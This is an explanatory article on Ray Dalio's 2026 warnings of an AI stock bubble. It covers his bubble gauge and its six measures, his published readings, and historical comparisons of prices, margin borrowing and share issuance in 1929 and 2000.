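# Ray Dalio's Bubble Indicators and AI Stocks in August 2026

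## What Dalio said in the interview, and the terms it uses

A stock market bubble is a rise in share prices far beyond what the companies' profits can support, and it usually ends in a steep fall. The best-known American bubbles ended in 1929, at the start of the Great Depression, and in 2000, when the shares of internet companies collapsed. Since 2025 a growing number of investors have warned of a bubble in AI stocks, meaning the shares of chipmakers, large cloud companies, AI developers and their suppliers. Ray Dalio is among the most prominent. He founded Bridgewater Associates, one of the world's largest hedge funds (private investment funds for institutions and the rich). On 30 July 2026 the British podcast *The Diary of a CEO* released a ninety-minute interview in which its host, Steven Bartlett, asked Dalio whether he saw signs of a bubble. Dalio answered, "Yeah. Yeah. Yeah," and spoke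 of "classic signs".

About fourteen minutes of the interview deal with the bubble, in two chapters near the start, according to the programme's own listing, The Diary Of CEO's *Ray Dalio* (2026). The rest covers jobs, gold and bitcoin, wealth taxes, the decline of Britain and the United States, and Dalio's theory of a "Big Cycle" of debt and political conflict that runs for about 80 years. The listing also includes a warning not to treat any of it as financial advice. The bubble was still the part that made headlines, especially after Lichtenberg (2026) wrote up the interview for Fortune on 4 August in *Ray Dalio on the AI bubble nearing 1929, 2000 levels*.

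Dalio started Bridgewater in 1975 and served over the years as its chief executive, chief investment officer and chairman (Breen, 2025, *75-Year-Old Billionaire Ray Dalio Just Sold His Last Shares*). On 30 September 2022 he gave up his voting rights and his post as co-chief investment officer (Fortune, 2022). In July 2025 he sold his remaining shares and left the board (Bloomberg, 2025, *Bridgewater Founder Dalio Sells His Remaining Stake in Firm*). Bridgewater bought the shares, according to a letter to its investors that the Reuters reporter Carolina Mandl saw. Dalio no longer has any say in the firm, so the views in the podcast are his own and not Bridgewater's.

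Dalio is still an active investor with money at stake in the markets. He told clients in 2025 that he would remain "a client and mentor", and Oninvest's *'A perfect ending'* adds that he stayed invested in Bridgewater's funds. In September 2025, he said he had also taken over the investments of his family office, the private firm that manages his fortune, according to Bloomberg's *Ray Dalio Embraces Family Office Life as CIO* (2025). Breen puts that fortune at $16 billion. These disclosures don't show whether he would gain or lose money if AI stocks fell.

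### Shares, bonds and prices

A share is a slice of ownership in a company. It gives its owner a claim on part of the profits but no guaranteed amount. A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell. The government or company that borrows the money promises fixed payments on fixed dates. A bond's yield is the annual return it pays at its current price if the buyer holds it to maturity, the date of the last payment. If a bond will pay $105 one year from now, a buyer who gets it for $100 earns 5%. If owners sell and the price drops to $98, the next buyer earns $7 on $98, or about 7.1%. So a bond's yield rises when its price falls, and new borrowers soon have to offer the higher rate as well.

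Investors usually start judging whether a share is expensive with the price-to-earnings ratio (P/E), which is the share price divided by the company's yearly profit per share. A $100 share in a company that earns $4 per share has a P/E of 25. That profit is 4% of the price, less than the 5% on the bond above, so buying the share makes sense only if profits grow. A high P/E doesn't by itself show that a share is overpriced, because that growth may come. But because expensive shares depend on growth, higher bond yields put particular pressure on them.

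Issuance is the sale of new shares by companies. An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange. In June 2026, SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, held the largest IPO ever. Investors buy new shares with cash that could have gone into older shares or, often, with cash from older shares they sold.

### From a real technology to a forced sale

Dalio thinks AI is a revolutionary technology. On the podcast, he compared it to electrification in the 1920s and the internet in the 1990s, according to 董's *达利欧重大判断*, a Chinese account of the episode. But Dalio complains that buyers pay no attention to price.

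Dalio thinks good technologies reliably lead to bad prices because of how both companies and investors behave. A company facing a new technology can spend enormous sums to win its market without asking whether the sums are too large, or it can hold back and lose the market to a rival, and many overspend. "Nobody can get it exactly right," he said in a television interview on 3 June, which Bloomberg's *Dalio Sees AI Bubble Bursting as Wealth Is Converted Into Money* (2026) reports. Investors mistake a bet on the technology for a bet on the shares. Suppose a company earns $2 per share and investors pay $100 per share, a P/E of 50. Over the next few years profits double to $4 per share, as the optimists hoped, but enthusiasm cools and the P/E falls to 20. The share price is now $80, so those investors have lost a fifth of their money even though they were right about the technology.

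Dalio also pointed to unsophisticated investors who make leveraged bets, meaning bets enlarged with borrowed money or its equivalent. He singled out leveraged ETFs and said of the people who buy them, "It's more like they're crapshooting." Leveraged ETFs are listed funds that aim to deliver a multiple of the daily return of an index or share. If an index falls 5% in a day, a fund that aims for twice its daily return loses about 10%.

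Dalio's argument rests on a distinction he has been making for some time: "Wealth is not the same as money." Wealth is what a person's assets would fetch at the latest price, and money is what the person can spend. The two differ because the latest price comes from a small number of trades, but people apply it to all the shares in existence. On the podcast, Dalio gave the example of a start-up whose founder becomes a billionaire on paper after raising only $50 million. In a November 2025 essay quoted by Business Today (2025), he wrote that bubbles occur when financial wealth becomes "very large relative to the amount of money". He argues that they burst when people need money and must sell wealth to get it. According to Fortune's (2025) summary of the same essay, high prices alone don't burst a bubble. Dalio also gives less weight to bad earnings and changes of mood than most commentators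 do.

The distinction isn't enough by itself to identify a bubble. When one investor sells a share, another buys it, so the money only changes hands, and even in calm markets the owners of shares could never all cash out at today's price. But the distinction does explain why it matters so much when people need cash. Buyers absorb the shares if owners sell at different times, but if many owners need cash in the same month, they have to take whatever price the few people with spare cash will offer.

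Debt is the most obvious reason for such a need, and the interview includes an example. An investor buys a share in an AI company for $100 and borrows $50 against it. Then the market turns, everyone wants cash, and the share falls to $25. Bartlett offered this thought experiment and Dalio agreed, though Fortune credits it to Dalio. The table shows the investor's position as the share price falls, assuming the borrowed $50 is already spent and ignoring interest.

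| Price of the share | Loan | Left after selling the share and repaying the loan |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $50 | $50 |
| $75 | $50 | $25 |
| $50 | $50 | nothing |
| $25 | $50 | a debt of $25 |

An investor without a loan would also have lost $75 on paper, but could wait ten years for a recovery. The borrower may have to act within days, because a lender steps in before the share is worth less than the loan. Suppose, for illustration, that the contract limits the loan to 70% of the share's value. The borrower then has to find cash or sell once the price drops below about $71 (50 divided by 0.7). A sale pushes the price down a little further. Another investor, who borrowed only $40 on the same terms, was safe at $71 but has to find cash or sell at about $57. With enough borrowers, each round of sales can set off the next, and the price can reach $25 without any bad news about the company. Borrowing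 thus turns a fall in price into the need for cash that Dalio says ends bubbles.

In the last step, people who have become poorer spend less, which lowers other people's incomes, and Dalio expects a recession to follow. He also warns of political conflict, saying that after a bubble bursts "you have people at each other's throats". That warning depends on his Big Cycle theory, but a reader can doubt the theory and still accept the mechanism of forced selling.

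### Signs and triggers

Dalio separates the signs that a bubble exists from the triggers that end it. The signs are high prices, inexperienced owners and borrowed money. A trigger, which Dalio says "pricks" the bubble, is an event that forces owners to sell shares for cash. The three he named on the podcast were rising interest rates, more share issuance and wealth taxes. He had also treated a bubble's formation and its bursting as separate events on 3 June, as Lichtenberg (2026) noted at the time in *Ray Dalio warns the stock market is approaching 1929 and 2000 bubble*.

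The triggers work in different ways. When interest rates rise, borrowers owe more each month, and some sell assets to pay. A wealth tax is a yearly charge on what people own, whatever their income. At 2%, the rate Bartlett and Dalio discussed later in the episode, a founder with $1 billion in shares would owe $20 million a year, and one with little other money would have to sell shares to pay it. Issuance fits the definition less neatly, since a company that sells new shares usually isn't forcing anyone else to sell, but competing with existing owners for buyers. If the flow of new shares grows faster than the flow of cash into the market, prices have to fall, which puts borrowers under pressure.

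Press summaries of the interview usually list three signals: high prices, rising interest rates and a surge of new shares. High prices are a sign of a bubble, while the other two are triggers. High prices with steady interest rates would mean, on his account, a bubble that nothing is yet pricking. Rising rates in a cheap market would mean trouble of some kind, but no bubble. Adding the three signals together when checking Dalio's claim against data would hide the difference between these cases.

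Issuance can reasonably be on both lists. Lichtenberg's August article presents it as a warning sign of a bubble and as a force that ends one. Owen Lamont of Acadian Asset Management, whom the article cites, counts a surge of issuance among four marks of a bubble. The reasoning is that companies know their own business better than outsiders do and like to sell shares when the price is high. Dalio told a story consistent with this. A friend who runs an AI company was raising hundreds of millions of dollars because he expected a downturn, and planned to use the money to buy struggling competitors afterwards. This is only one anecdote about an unnamed company, but it describes a seller who adds to the supply of shares because he thinks cash will soon be worth more than shares.

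### Agreement with Grantham, and advice

Bartlett introduced the subject by mentioning an earlier guest, Jeremy Grantham, co-founder of the Boston investment firm GMO. Grantham had appeared on the podcast on 25 June, in the episode *Stock Market EMERGENCY* (2026), and had called the AI bubble the biggest in American history. Dalio said, "He's right."

Dalio's reply does not commit him to a date for a collapse, as Grantham's comments did. Herald Business quotes Grantham as expecting one "certainly within a few years" and possibly within days, and the subtitle of his episode put it in the coming weeks. The word "biggest" also does not fit easily with what Dalio had said eight weeks earlier, when he placed the market near the levels of 1929 and 2000 but still below them. He may have meant the number of dollars at stake, or he may just have been agreeing with the general direction of the question.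 He went on to say that a bubble is "a degree thing", so whether there is one matters less than how far it has gone. Dalio uses the word to mean an unsustainably high price, and a price can be unsustainable by a little or by a lot.

Lichtenberg lists Grantham's correct warnings about Japan before its crash in the early 1990s, internet shares in the late 1990s, and American housing in 2007. Grantham is also frank about the risk of being early. The Miami Herald quotes his saying that "the market can stay irrational longer than the client can stay patient."

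In keeping with that caution, Dalio told listeners to diversify, or hold assets that are unlikely to all fall together, and not to try to time the market by selling before a crash and buying back at the bottom. He called cash the worst investment over the long run and said he preferred gold to bitcoin. He had given similar advice in November 2025, when a headline on Fortune's *Ray Dalio* page quoted him as saying "Don't sell just because there's a bubble", with a warning of low returns over the next ten years. Dalio can say there is a bubble and still advise against selling because the signs of a bubble are different from the triggers of a crash. A high price lowers the return a buyer can expect over many years, but it isn't a guide to when owners will need cash, and a person who sells because of the price alone may watch it climb for a long time.

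### No reading in the discussion of the bubble

Dalio measures the degree of a bubble with his bubble gauge, a composite index of six measures scored against past US markets. He gave no reading from it in the opening part of the podcast, where he discussed the bubble, and Lichtenberg's write-up contains none. The comparison of levels with 1929 and 2000 that became attached to the interview comes from his television appearance on 3 June, when he cited his indicators and said the market was rising "close to—not at—the same level". On the podcast, he used the two dates as examples of times when buyers of revolutionary technologies forgot about price. He continued his warnings in September, when he predicted both great gains in productivity and a bubble with "devastating effects", as Pringle (2026) reported in *Bulls and doomers are both right on AI, says Ray Dalio*.

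A listener can test each step of Dalio's reasoning in the interview by checking whether buyers ignore price, whether they have borrowed, and whether something will make them need cash. "Classic signs" is an experienced investor's judgement, and he gave no number, date or list of shares to go with it. Measuring how far AI stocks had gone towards a bubble by the summer of 2026 requires the gauge and the market data.

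## Dalio's bubble gauge: six measures and its published readings

Around 2012, Dalio wrote down what he thought made a bubble and turned his criteria into rules that a computer can apply to any market. In February 2021, when small investors were pouring into technology shares, his Bridgewater essay *Stock Market Bubble?* described how the rules work for American shares. *Ray Dalio’s Bubble Indicator Is Showing Warning Signs in Emerging Tech Stocks* (Segal, 2021) reported on the essay on 22 February.

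The gauge combines six measures of how closely a market resembles past bubbles. Dalio usually reports each one as a percentile. If a measure is at the 82nd percentile, the market looks more like a bubble on that measure than it did in about 82% of the historical record. In February 2021 the gauge as a whole was at about the 77th percentile for US shares, compared with the 100th in both 1929 and 2000.

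### The six measures

The **price** measure compares share prices with traditional indicators of value, such as earnings per share or book value per share (a company's assets minus its debts), according to interactive investor's *What Ray Dalio’s ‘bubble indicator’ says about the Magnificent Seven*. Dalio has also mentioned present value, the worth today of an asset's future payments at current interest rates. The price measure was at about the 82nd percentile in February 2021, below its levels in 1929 and 2000.

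**Unsustainable conditions.** Bridgewater calculates how fast profits would have to grow for shares to return more than bonds. It doesn't publish the formula, but a simplified example illustrates it. Suppose again that a $100 share has earnings of $4, and that the company pays all $4 to shareholders every year. The owner's yearly return is about 4% plus the growth rate of profits. If bonds yield 5%, profits have to grow by more than 1% a year for the share to do better. If the share price rises to $133, the $4 is only 3% of the price, and profits have to grow by more than 2%. The same is true if the price stays at $100 but bond yields rise to 6%. The more growth a price requires, the less likely companies are to deliver it. In February 2021 this measure was at about the 77th percentile, compared with the 100th in 1929 and 2000. Shares were expensive in 2021, but bonds paid so little that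 shares didn't compare badly with them.

**New buyers.** People who have never owned shares tend to start buying because prices have already risen, and Dalio regards most of them as unsophisticated. This measure was the highest of the six in February 2021, at the 95th percentile. Poke, in *Dalio’s 6-point checklist for spotting bubbles*, wrote that it had not been so high since 2000, and attributed this partly to cheap brokers such as Robinhood but more to the soaring prices of Tesla, bitcoin and the video game retailer GameStop.

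**Sentiment.** Dalio treats widespread optimism as a warning because optimists have mostly bought already, so they have less money to invest and more shares to sell. The sentiment measure was at about the 85th percentile in February 2021. The IPO market was the hottest since 2000, partly because of SPACs, shell companies that raise money first and then look for a business to buy. Professional fund managers were only about as optimistic as usual, which held the reading down.

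**Borrowing** is the closest of the six measures to Dalio's account of how bubbles end. Bridgewater counts options as a form of borrowing. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a set date. It costs a fraction of the share price, so its owner can gain or lose a large percentage on a small move in the share. In February 2021, trading in call options on single shares was at a record, mostly because of small investors, but other investors weren't borrowing excessively. The measure was then just below the 80th percentile.

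**Forward purchases** are goods people buy well before they need them, either to speculate or to protect themselves against higher prices. For example, a builder might fill a warehouse with copper for fear that its price will rise. Dalio finds this measure most useful for commodities and property. For shares, Bridgewater looks mainly at takeovers and capital expenditure, which is companies' spending on assets such as factories and infrastructure. A company that builds a lot is betting that demand will keep growing. The pandemic had cut capital expenditure by February 2021, and Poke put the measure at only about the 10th percentile. AI companies' spending on data centres would count towards this measure.

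### From single shares to the whole market

For each share, Bridgewater combines several statistics into a gauge for each of the six measures, then combines the gauges into one index. It then combines the share indices into a reading for the whole market.

This makes it possible to identify which companies are in a bubble. In February 2021, about 50 of the 1,000 largest US companies (5%) were in one, most of them young technology companies. The proportion was about twice as high at the peak in 2000, which implies that roughly nine in ten large companies were not in a bubble by these measures even when the market as a whole was at the 100th percentile. Dalio put the bubble companies of 2021 into a basket to track their prices. He likened their rise to that of internet shares in the late 1990s and the "Nifty Fifty", a group of fashionable growth companies in the early 1970s.

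A market-wide reading is therefore a crude way to judge AI stocks. They could be in an extreme bubble while the market as a whole is at the 77th percentile, as young technology companies were in 2021. How much a few overpriced giants would move the overall reading depends on whether Bridgewater weights companies by size, and Dalio doesn't disclose the exact construction because it is proprietary. He has shown readings for the separate measures and some of the charts behind them, but not the full list of statistics, the weights or the score at which a share counts as being in a bubble.

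Dalio's 2021 essay included a table that labelled each measure, and Poke noted that none of the six was labelled "bubble", not even new buyers at the 95th percentile. The label must either require a very high percentile or depend on something else as well. The overall reading of 77 for February 2021 is also not a plain average of the six measures, which is about 71 if borrowing is taken as 79 and forward purchases as 10. Bridgewater may give some measures more weight. It may also rank the combined score against the score's past values. The six measures rarely peak together, so an average of 71 would be unusually high and could easily rank at the 77th percentile.

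### Where the interview's signals fit

Of the three signals that press summaries took from the podcast, only high prices have a measure of their own in the gauge.

Interest rates affect the gauge mainly through its comparison of shares with bonds. In a television interview on 3 June 2026, Dalio said that bond prices had fallen and share prices had risen, so expected returns from shares were now low relative to those from bonds (partial transcript in *AI Bubble Will Burst Eventually Says Bridgewater's Ray Dalio*, 2026). In the simplified example above, both changes raise the profit growth required. Higher yields can therefore both raise the gauge and burst the bubble, so Dalio's signs and triggers are not entirely separate.

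Dalio counts new shares under sentiment, where a rush of IPOs is evidence of investors' mood. On the podcast he was concerned instead with the supply of shares. By that argument, a company that buys back its own shares should support prices, because it reduces the supply. But in the 2021 essay Dalio counted buybacks as a form of corporate exuberance, so more of them would have raised the sentiment reading. He gave their modest level as one reason why sentiment fell short of past bubbles.

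He also complained on the podcast about leveraged ETFs, which fit easily under the gauge's measure of borrowing, and naive buyers, who fit easily under its measure of new buyers. None of the gauge's measures covers wealth taxes.

### The published readings

The table lists Dalio's readings for the US market as a whole.

| Date of reading | Reading |
|---|---|
| 1929 peak | 100th percentile |
| 2000 peak | 100th percentile |
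| February 2021 | 77th percentile |
| January 2022 | 70% of the way to the highest bubble |
| May 2022 | 40th percentile |
| March 2024 | 52nd percentile |
| October 2025 | "relatively high", no number |
| November 2025 | "about 80%" of 1929 and 2000 |
| 3 June 2026 | "close to—not at" 1929 and 2000 |

Both 2022 readings come from *The Popping of the Bubble Stocks* (Dalio, 2022), published that May. In January, Dalio had judged that the market was on the edge of a bubble and that young technology companies such as Tesla and Roku were deep inside one. By May, the bubble stocks had lost about a third of their value over twelve months, while the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, was roughly flat. Small investors had retreated and sentiment had turned negative. The gauge can evidently fall a long way in a few months without a comparable fall in the broad market, so a reading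 soon goes out of date. Dalio still thought US shares looked overvalued when the gauge was at the 40th percentile, so a low reading doesn't mean that shares are cheap.

In March 2024, a year into a strong rise in technology shares, Dalio concluded in *Are We in a Stock Market Bubble?* that there was no bubble. He judged the "Magnificent Seven" separately. These giant technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) made up more than a quarter of the S&P 500's value, and he called them a bit frothy but not in a full bubble. He mainly argued this by comparing Nvidia, which makes the leading AI chips, with Cisco, which made networking equipment for the early internet. Their share prices had followed similar paths, but Nvidia traded at about 27 times the earnings analysts expected two years ahead, while Cisco had reached 100 times. Nvidia's profits had also grown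 along with its price, and it had real orders to support the forecasts.

That is the closest Dalio has come to publishing a gauge reading for AI stocks, but he had doubts about it. The price measure relied partly on analysts' growth forecasts, and he wrote that generative AI was not his team's area of expertise. If the analysts were too optimistic, the gauge would have made these companies look cheaper than they were.

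The breakdowns for 2021, 2022 and 2024 show how different combinations of the six measures can produce a given reading. The 2022 column uses the full text of that year's essay, which Nordot republished. The numbers are percentiles, and most are approximate.

| Measure | February 2021 | May 2022 | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 82 | 50 | 73 |
| Unsustainable conditions | 77 | 60 | 67 |
| New buyers | 95 | near the pre-pandemic average | 55 |
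| Sentiment | 85 | significantly negative | neutral to slightly positive |
| Borrowing | just under 80 | 50 | 23 |
| Forward purchases | 10 | 40 | 38 |
| **Whole gauge** | **77** | **40** | **52** |

The price measure was not much lower in March 2024 than in February 2021. The overall reading fell by 25 points mainly because investors had borrowed far less and fewer new buyers were entering the market. The measure of forward purchases rose, and for the Magnificent Seven it already looked frothy. Those companies' capital expenditure was at a record as a share of both their own sales and the economy.

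The readings since then are vaguer. On 28 October 2025, Dalio said at a conference in Riyadh that the indicator was relatively high and compared the market to 1927–28 or 1998–99, a year or two before the crashes, according to investingLive's *Dalio warns of swelling market bubble and ‘ticking time bomb’ U.S. deficit*. Gill's *Ray Dalio Reportedly Says We’re 80% Into A Full-Blown ‘AI Bubble’* reports that he told CNBC three weeks later, "we're about 80% of where we were in those two historical periods".

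Neither Dalio nor Bridgewater appears to have published a number for the gauge in 2026. In January Dalio described AI as in the early stages of a bubble (Fortune, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with 80% unless he meant AI alone, not the whole market. On 3 June he compared the market with 1929 and 2000 and said it was still rising towards those levels. The reading had therefore presumably gone up since November, but "close to" could mean 85% or 98%.

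### Percentiles and percentages

The 2025 reading of "about 80%" can be compared with the readings of 77 in 2021 and 52 in 2024 only if it means the 80th percentile.

A percentile is the share of past readings that were lower, not the current reading as a percentage of a past peak. Suppose a market's P/E was between 10 and 20 for 80 of the past 100 years and above 20 for the other 20, with a record of 44. A P/E of 20 would be at the 80th percentile but less than half the record. A P/E of 35 would be about 80% of the record and might be at the 97th percentile.

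Dalio may well have meant the percentile. On that scale 1929 and 2000 are both at 100, so a market at the 80th percentile is, arithmetically, at 80% of their level. His 2022 essay gave "70% of the way" and "40th percentile" side by side as readings of the same indicator, as if they were interchangeable. If he did mean the percentile, the market in November 2025 was barely more bubble-like than in February 2021, and readings that high have been fairly common. ForexLive's *Dalio gauge shows equity markets frothy but not in a bubble* counts at least 14 times since 1920 when the gauge was above 77, based on the chart in the 2021 essay. If the percentile ranks the market against the whole series since 1910, the gauge spent about 25 of those 111 years above 77.

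Dalio's wording also allows the other interpretation, that the excess itself was 80% as large as in 1929 and 2000. That would be much rarer and more alarming. Many readers took the remark this way, and Fortune wrote of 80% of the "euphoria" before the two crashes.

The percentile scale also stops at 100, the reading for both 1929 and 2000. It therefore can't show which was the bigger bubble, and a market more extreme than either would get the same reading.

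### Changes in the record and the ingredients

The chart in the 2021 essay starts in 1910, but the 2022 chart starts in 1900, and Dalio gave 1900 as the start date again in November 2025. Adding those ten years to a 111-year record would have a limited effect, moving a reading of 77 to 79 if all ten were calmer than 2021 and to 71 if all ten were more bubble-like.

Gaps in the early data are more serious. Dalio acknowledged in 2022 and 2024 that Bridgewater's figures for new buyers, and for some of the other measures, don't go back to the 1920s. He relied on accounts from the time to say that new buyers had rushed into the market. Yet the table in the 2021 essay, as Poke describes it, labelled all six measures "frothy" or "bubble" for the 1920s. At least one of those labels must be based on something other than a continuous series. The reading of 100 for 1929 is probably based on fewer statistics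 than the reading for 2000.

The two readings of 100 are also weak evidence that the gauge works. Dalio chose the criteria after studying both bubbles, so their high scores are unsurprising. The year 2007 is more informative. Poke notes that neither price nor unsustainable conditions signalled a bubble in US shares that year, just before a financial crisis that began in housing and banking and caused the stock market to fall.

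Descriptions of the gauge's components have also changed. In October 2025 investingLive wrote that the gauge covered valuations, ownership patterns and financing. A few weeks later Gill listed leverage, money supply and wealth concentration. In June 2026 Lichtenberg listed sentiment, concentration and valuation. Some of the differences between these journalists' summaries are just wording. For example, financing is another name for borrowing, and ownership patterns could include new buyers. But money supply and wealth concentration aren't among the six measures.

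They do appear in the essay Dalio published on the day of the CNBC interview, which uses a separate measure, the value of shares relative to the amount of money. By that measure, the market was at its highest in at least 120 years, according to Business Today. It was therefore already above its 1929 and 2000 levels, while the gauge put it at only 80% of them. Dalio may have confused the two measures in conversation or changed the gauge.

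It's also unclear who now calculates the gauge. Bridgewater published the readings from 2021 to 2024 under its own name, with charts. Dalio gave the later readings in interviews, after he had left the firm. Neither Gill's report nor Lichtenberg's breaks the reading down by measure. The comparison that drew so much attention in the summer of 2026 is the least documented in the series, and outsiders can't tell whether prices, borrowing or something else brought the market "close to" 1929.

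### What Dalio says about timing

Dalio has never presented the gauge as a way to predict the date of a crash. In the 2021 essay, he wrote that it shows only "what neighborhood these stocks are in", that it isn't perfectly accurate, and that using it to time the top or bottom of a market is "precarious". He recommended combining it with separate timing indicators.

Dalio claimed that the gauge was a pretty good predictor of which shares would do better than others over the following three to five years. That is a reason to prefer non-bubble shares to bubble shares, which is how Bridgewater was using the gauge at the time, but not a reason to leave the stock market. The essay contains no test that would let a reader check the claim.

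Dalio repeated the warning about timing when he gave the 80% reading in November 2025. He said that there was a bubble but nothing had pricked it yet, and that "A lot can go up before the bubble bursts", as quoted in *Nvidia turns negative after Ray Dalio warns the latest market boom* (Roytburg, 2025). *AI泡沫即将破裂”？* (金融界, 2026) reports that he told a conference in Singapore on 7 October 2026 that the bursting point was very close. He based this view on rising interest rates and the debt behind AI investment, according to the same article.

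## Prices, interest rates and share issuance in 1929 and 2000

Dalio's gauge puts both 1929 and 2000 at the 100th percentile. However, shares were about a third more expensive in 2000 by the usual long-run measure, and buyers relied far more on borrowed money in 1929.

That long-run measure is CAPE, the cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio, which the Yale economist Robert Shiller popularized. It divides the share price by average inflation-adjusted earnings over the past ten years, because one year's profit can be unusually high or low. Suppose a company earns $5 per share for nine years and $10 in a boom year, and its share price is then $150. Its P/E is 15 on the boom year's earnings but about 27 on its ten-year average of $5.50.

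### The 1929 peak

The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, rose from 63 in August 1921 to 381 in September 1929, according to *Stock Market Crash of 1929* by Richardson, Komai and colleagues. In Shiller's dataset, CAPE rose from about 19 in January 1928 to 27 in January 1929 and 32.6 in the month of the peak, a record at the time. An investor who treated a CAPE of 25 as the danger line would therefore have had between eight and twenty months' warning.

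Share prices looked less extreme relative to the latest year's profits. Crossing Wall Street's *How Overpriced Were Stocks in 1929?* uses Shiller's monthly data, which give a P/E of 20.2 and a dividend yield of 3% for September 1929. White (2004) reviews two other estimates in *Bubbles and Busts*. Gerald Sirkin found a median P/E of 20.4 among the Dow companies, up from 12 to 15 before the boom. Barrie Wigmore, who studied individual shares, found an average of 30, with some above 100. Sirkin argued that the median was reasonable if profits kept growing at their pace since 1925, 8.9% a year, for ten years. But inflation-adjusted earnings fell by two-thirds between 1929 and 1932.

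A few economists still deny that shares were too expensive in 1929. Irving Fisher said that October that prices had reached "a permanently high plateau", and McGrattan and Prescott (2001) defend him in a paper titled *The Stock Market Crash of 1929: Irving Fisher Was Right!* They estimate the value of companies' assets, including intangible ones such as know-how, and conclude that shares were cheap even at the peak.

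The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had been trying to restrain the boom for more than a year and a half, mainly through the discount rate, which it charges banks that borrow from it. It had cut the rate from 4% to 3.5% in August 1927, but raised it to 5% in three steps between January and August 1928. It did not raise the rate again, to 6%, until August 1929. Shares kept climbing, and White puts their inflation-adjusted return for 1928 at 39%.

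The Fed paused for a year because its officials disagreed. Between February and August 1929, the New York branch asked eleven times to raise the rate, and the Board in Washington refused. The Board wanted to press banks not to lend to speculators instead, because a higher rate would also make credit more expensive for businesses. Banks under its supervision stopped increasing their loans to brokers, but other banks, companies and foreigners lent instead. Irving Fisher called these loans "bootleg" in *The stock market crash*.

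Brokers lent the money to their customers, who typically paid 10% of a share's price and borrowed the rest. Members of the New York Stock Exchange owed about $4.4 billion at the start of 1928 and $8.5 billion on 1 October 1929, roughly a tenth of the value of all the shares on the exchange. The interest rate on these brokers' loans rose from a little over 4% to between 8% and 9% in the summer of 1929, after briefly reaching 20% that March. At 8.5%, someone who bought a $100 share with a $90 loan owed $7.65 a year in interest and received about $3 in dividends, so the purchase made money only if the share price kept rising.

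This interest rate is hard to classify as either a sign or a trigger in Dalio's sense. John Maynard Keynes, whom Bierman quotes, wrote the day after the first big fall that speculation had driven up the rate of interest. Lenders were probably also charging for risk, since Rappoport and White found in *Was There a Bubble in the 1929 Stock Market?* that the premium on loans for buying shares behaved as it would if lenders feared that a bubble might burst. The discount rate is a better guide to how far the Fed had tightened.

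Issuance rose even faster than borrowing. Sales of new common shares were about $0.7 billion in 1927, $2.1 billion in 1928 and $5.1 billion in 1929, according to historical government statistics. The 1929 figure was about 6% of the exchange's market value. Many of the sellers were investment trusts, forerunners of mutual funds, which sold their own shares to the public and used the proceeds to buy other companies' shares. White counts 40 of them in 1921 and 750 in 1929. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith estimated that the trusts sold about $3 billion of securities in 1929.

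The argument that new shares drain cash from a market applies less to trusts, because they put most of the cash back. An industrial company could have a similar effect by selling shares and lending the proceeds to brokers. New shares therefore drained less cash during the boom than the issuance totals suggest. The drain grew in October, when companies called in their loans and brokers' customers had to find the cash.

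The Dow fell nearly 13% on 28 October 1929 and nearly 12% the next day. By mid-November it had lost almost half its value, and on 8 July 1932 it closed at 41.22, down 89% from its 1929 peak. It did not regain that peak until November 1954, though investors who reinvested their dividends recovered years earlier. To represent smaller companies, White uses an index that gives every share equal weight. That index peaked in February 1929, seven months before the Dow, and recovered in September 1945.

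### Tighter money or weakening business

The American economy peaked in August 1929, the month of the last discount-rate rise and just before share prices began to fall. This timing is the main reason economists still argue about what ended the boom.

On one account, the Fed caused both the recession and the crash. Richardson and colleagues explain that most large economies were on the gold standard, which tied their currencies to gold, so higher American rates forced other central banks to raise theirs. Tight money pushed economies around the world into recession, and trade shrank. The crash then frightened consumers out of buying cars and other expensive goods, which deepened a contraction that had begun in the summer. Richardson and colleagues consider this account the consensus, but note that Allan Meltzer, a historian of the Fed, saw the crash as a symptom of the contraction, not a contributing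 cause.

Tight money and weakening business are compatible explanations, since the first may have caused the second. Meltzer's disagreement is about how the crash affected the economy afterwards. The timing is harder to explain. The rate rises of 1928 took more than a year to end the boom, if they ended it at all. The alternative is that the boom ended because of the final rise, of one percentage point in August 1929, even though it had survived the previous one and a half points.

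Bierman gives a more immediate cause, which is bad news about electric utilities in October. Their shares fell sharply, investors who had bought with borrowed money had to sell, and the panic spread to all shares. This is close to Dalio's account of forced selling, except that the selling began with bad news about companies. The Money Illusion's *What caused the 1929 crash?*, written by an economist, expresses doubt that anyone will ever fully understand the crash.

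The Dow took 25 years to regain its 1929 peak more because of the Great Depression than because of how high prices were in 1929. In October 1987, American shares fell about as suddenly as in 1929, after a boom that followed almost the same path. White shows that the Dow was back at its 1987 peak by July 1989. The same length of time after the 1929 peak, it was still down 64%. The Fed supplied banks and brokers with credit in both crashes, but after 1929 it soon returned to tight money, and bank failures followed.

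### The 2000 peak

CAPE reached 44.2 in December 1999, according to Shiller's dataset. Some summaries of Shiller's work, including one by Innerloop Wiki, give 47.2 for 2000. The Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, peaked on 10 March 2000, and the S&P 500 peaked two weeks later.

CAPE had given a very early warning. Yale Alumni Magazine's *They called him “Mr. Bubble”* recounts that Shiller and a colleague showed the ratio to the Fed's chairman, Alan Greenspan, in late 1996, when it was above 25, its highest level since 1929. By January 1998 it had passed its 1929 peak, more than two years before the boom ended.

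The forward P/E divides the share price by the earnings analysts expect over the next twelve months. In March 2000 it was about 25 for the S&P 500, much lower than CAPE, because profits had grown quickly and analysts expected them to keep growing. Inflation-adjusted earnings instead halved between 2000 and 2001, according to the figures in White. No comparable forecasts exist for 1929.

Could faster growth have justified the prices? White describes a calculation by John Heaton and Deborah Lucas that uses a standard formula for the value of a share:

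P = D(1 + g) / (r − g)

Here P is the price, D the current yearly dividend, g the dividend's growth rate, and r the return investors require. Between 1872 and 1998, the average price was 28 times the dividend and inflation-adjusted growth was 1.4% a year, which implies a required return of 5%. By 1998 the price was 48 times the dividend. With the same required return, growth would have to be 2.9% a year for ever, about twice the historical rate. Heaton and Lucas thought this implausible. Such disputes are hard to settle because an extra 1.5 percentage points of expected growth raises the fair price by about 70%, and nobody can observe growth in the distant future.

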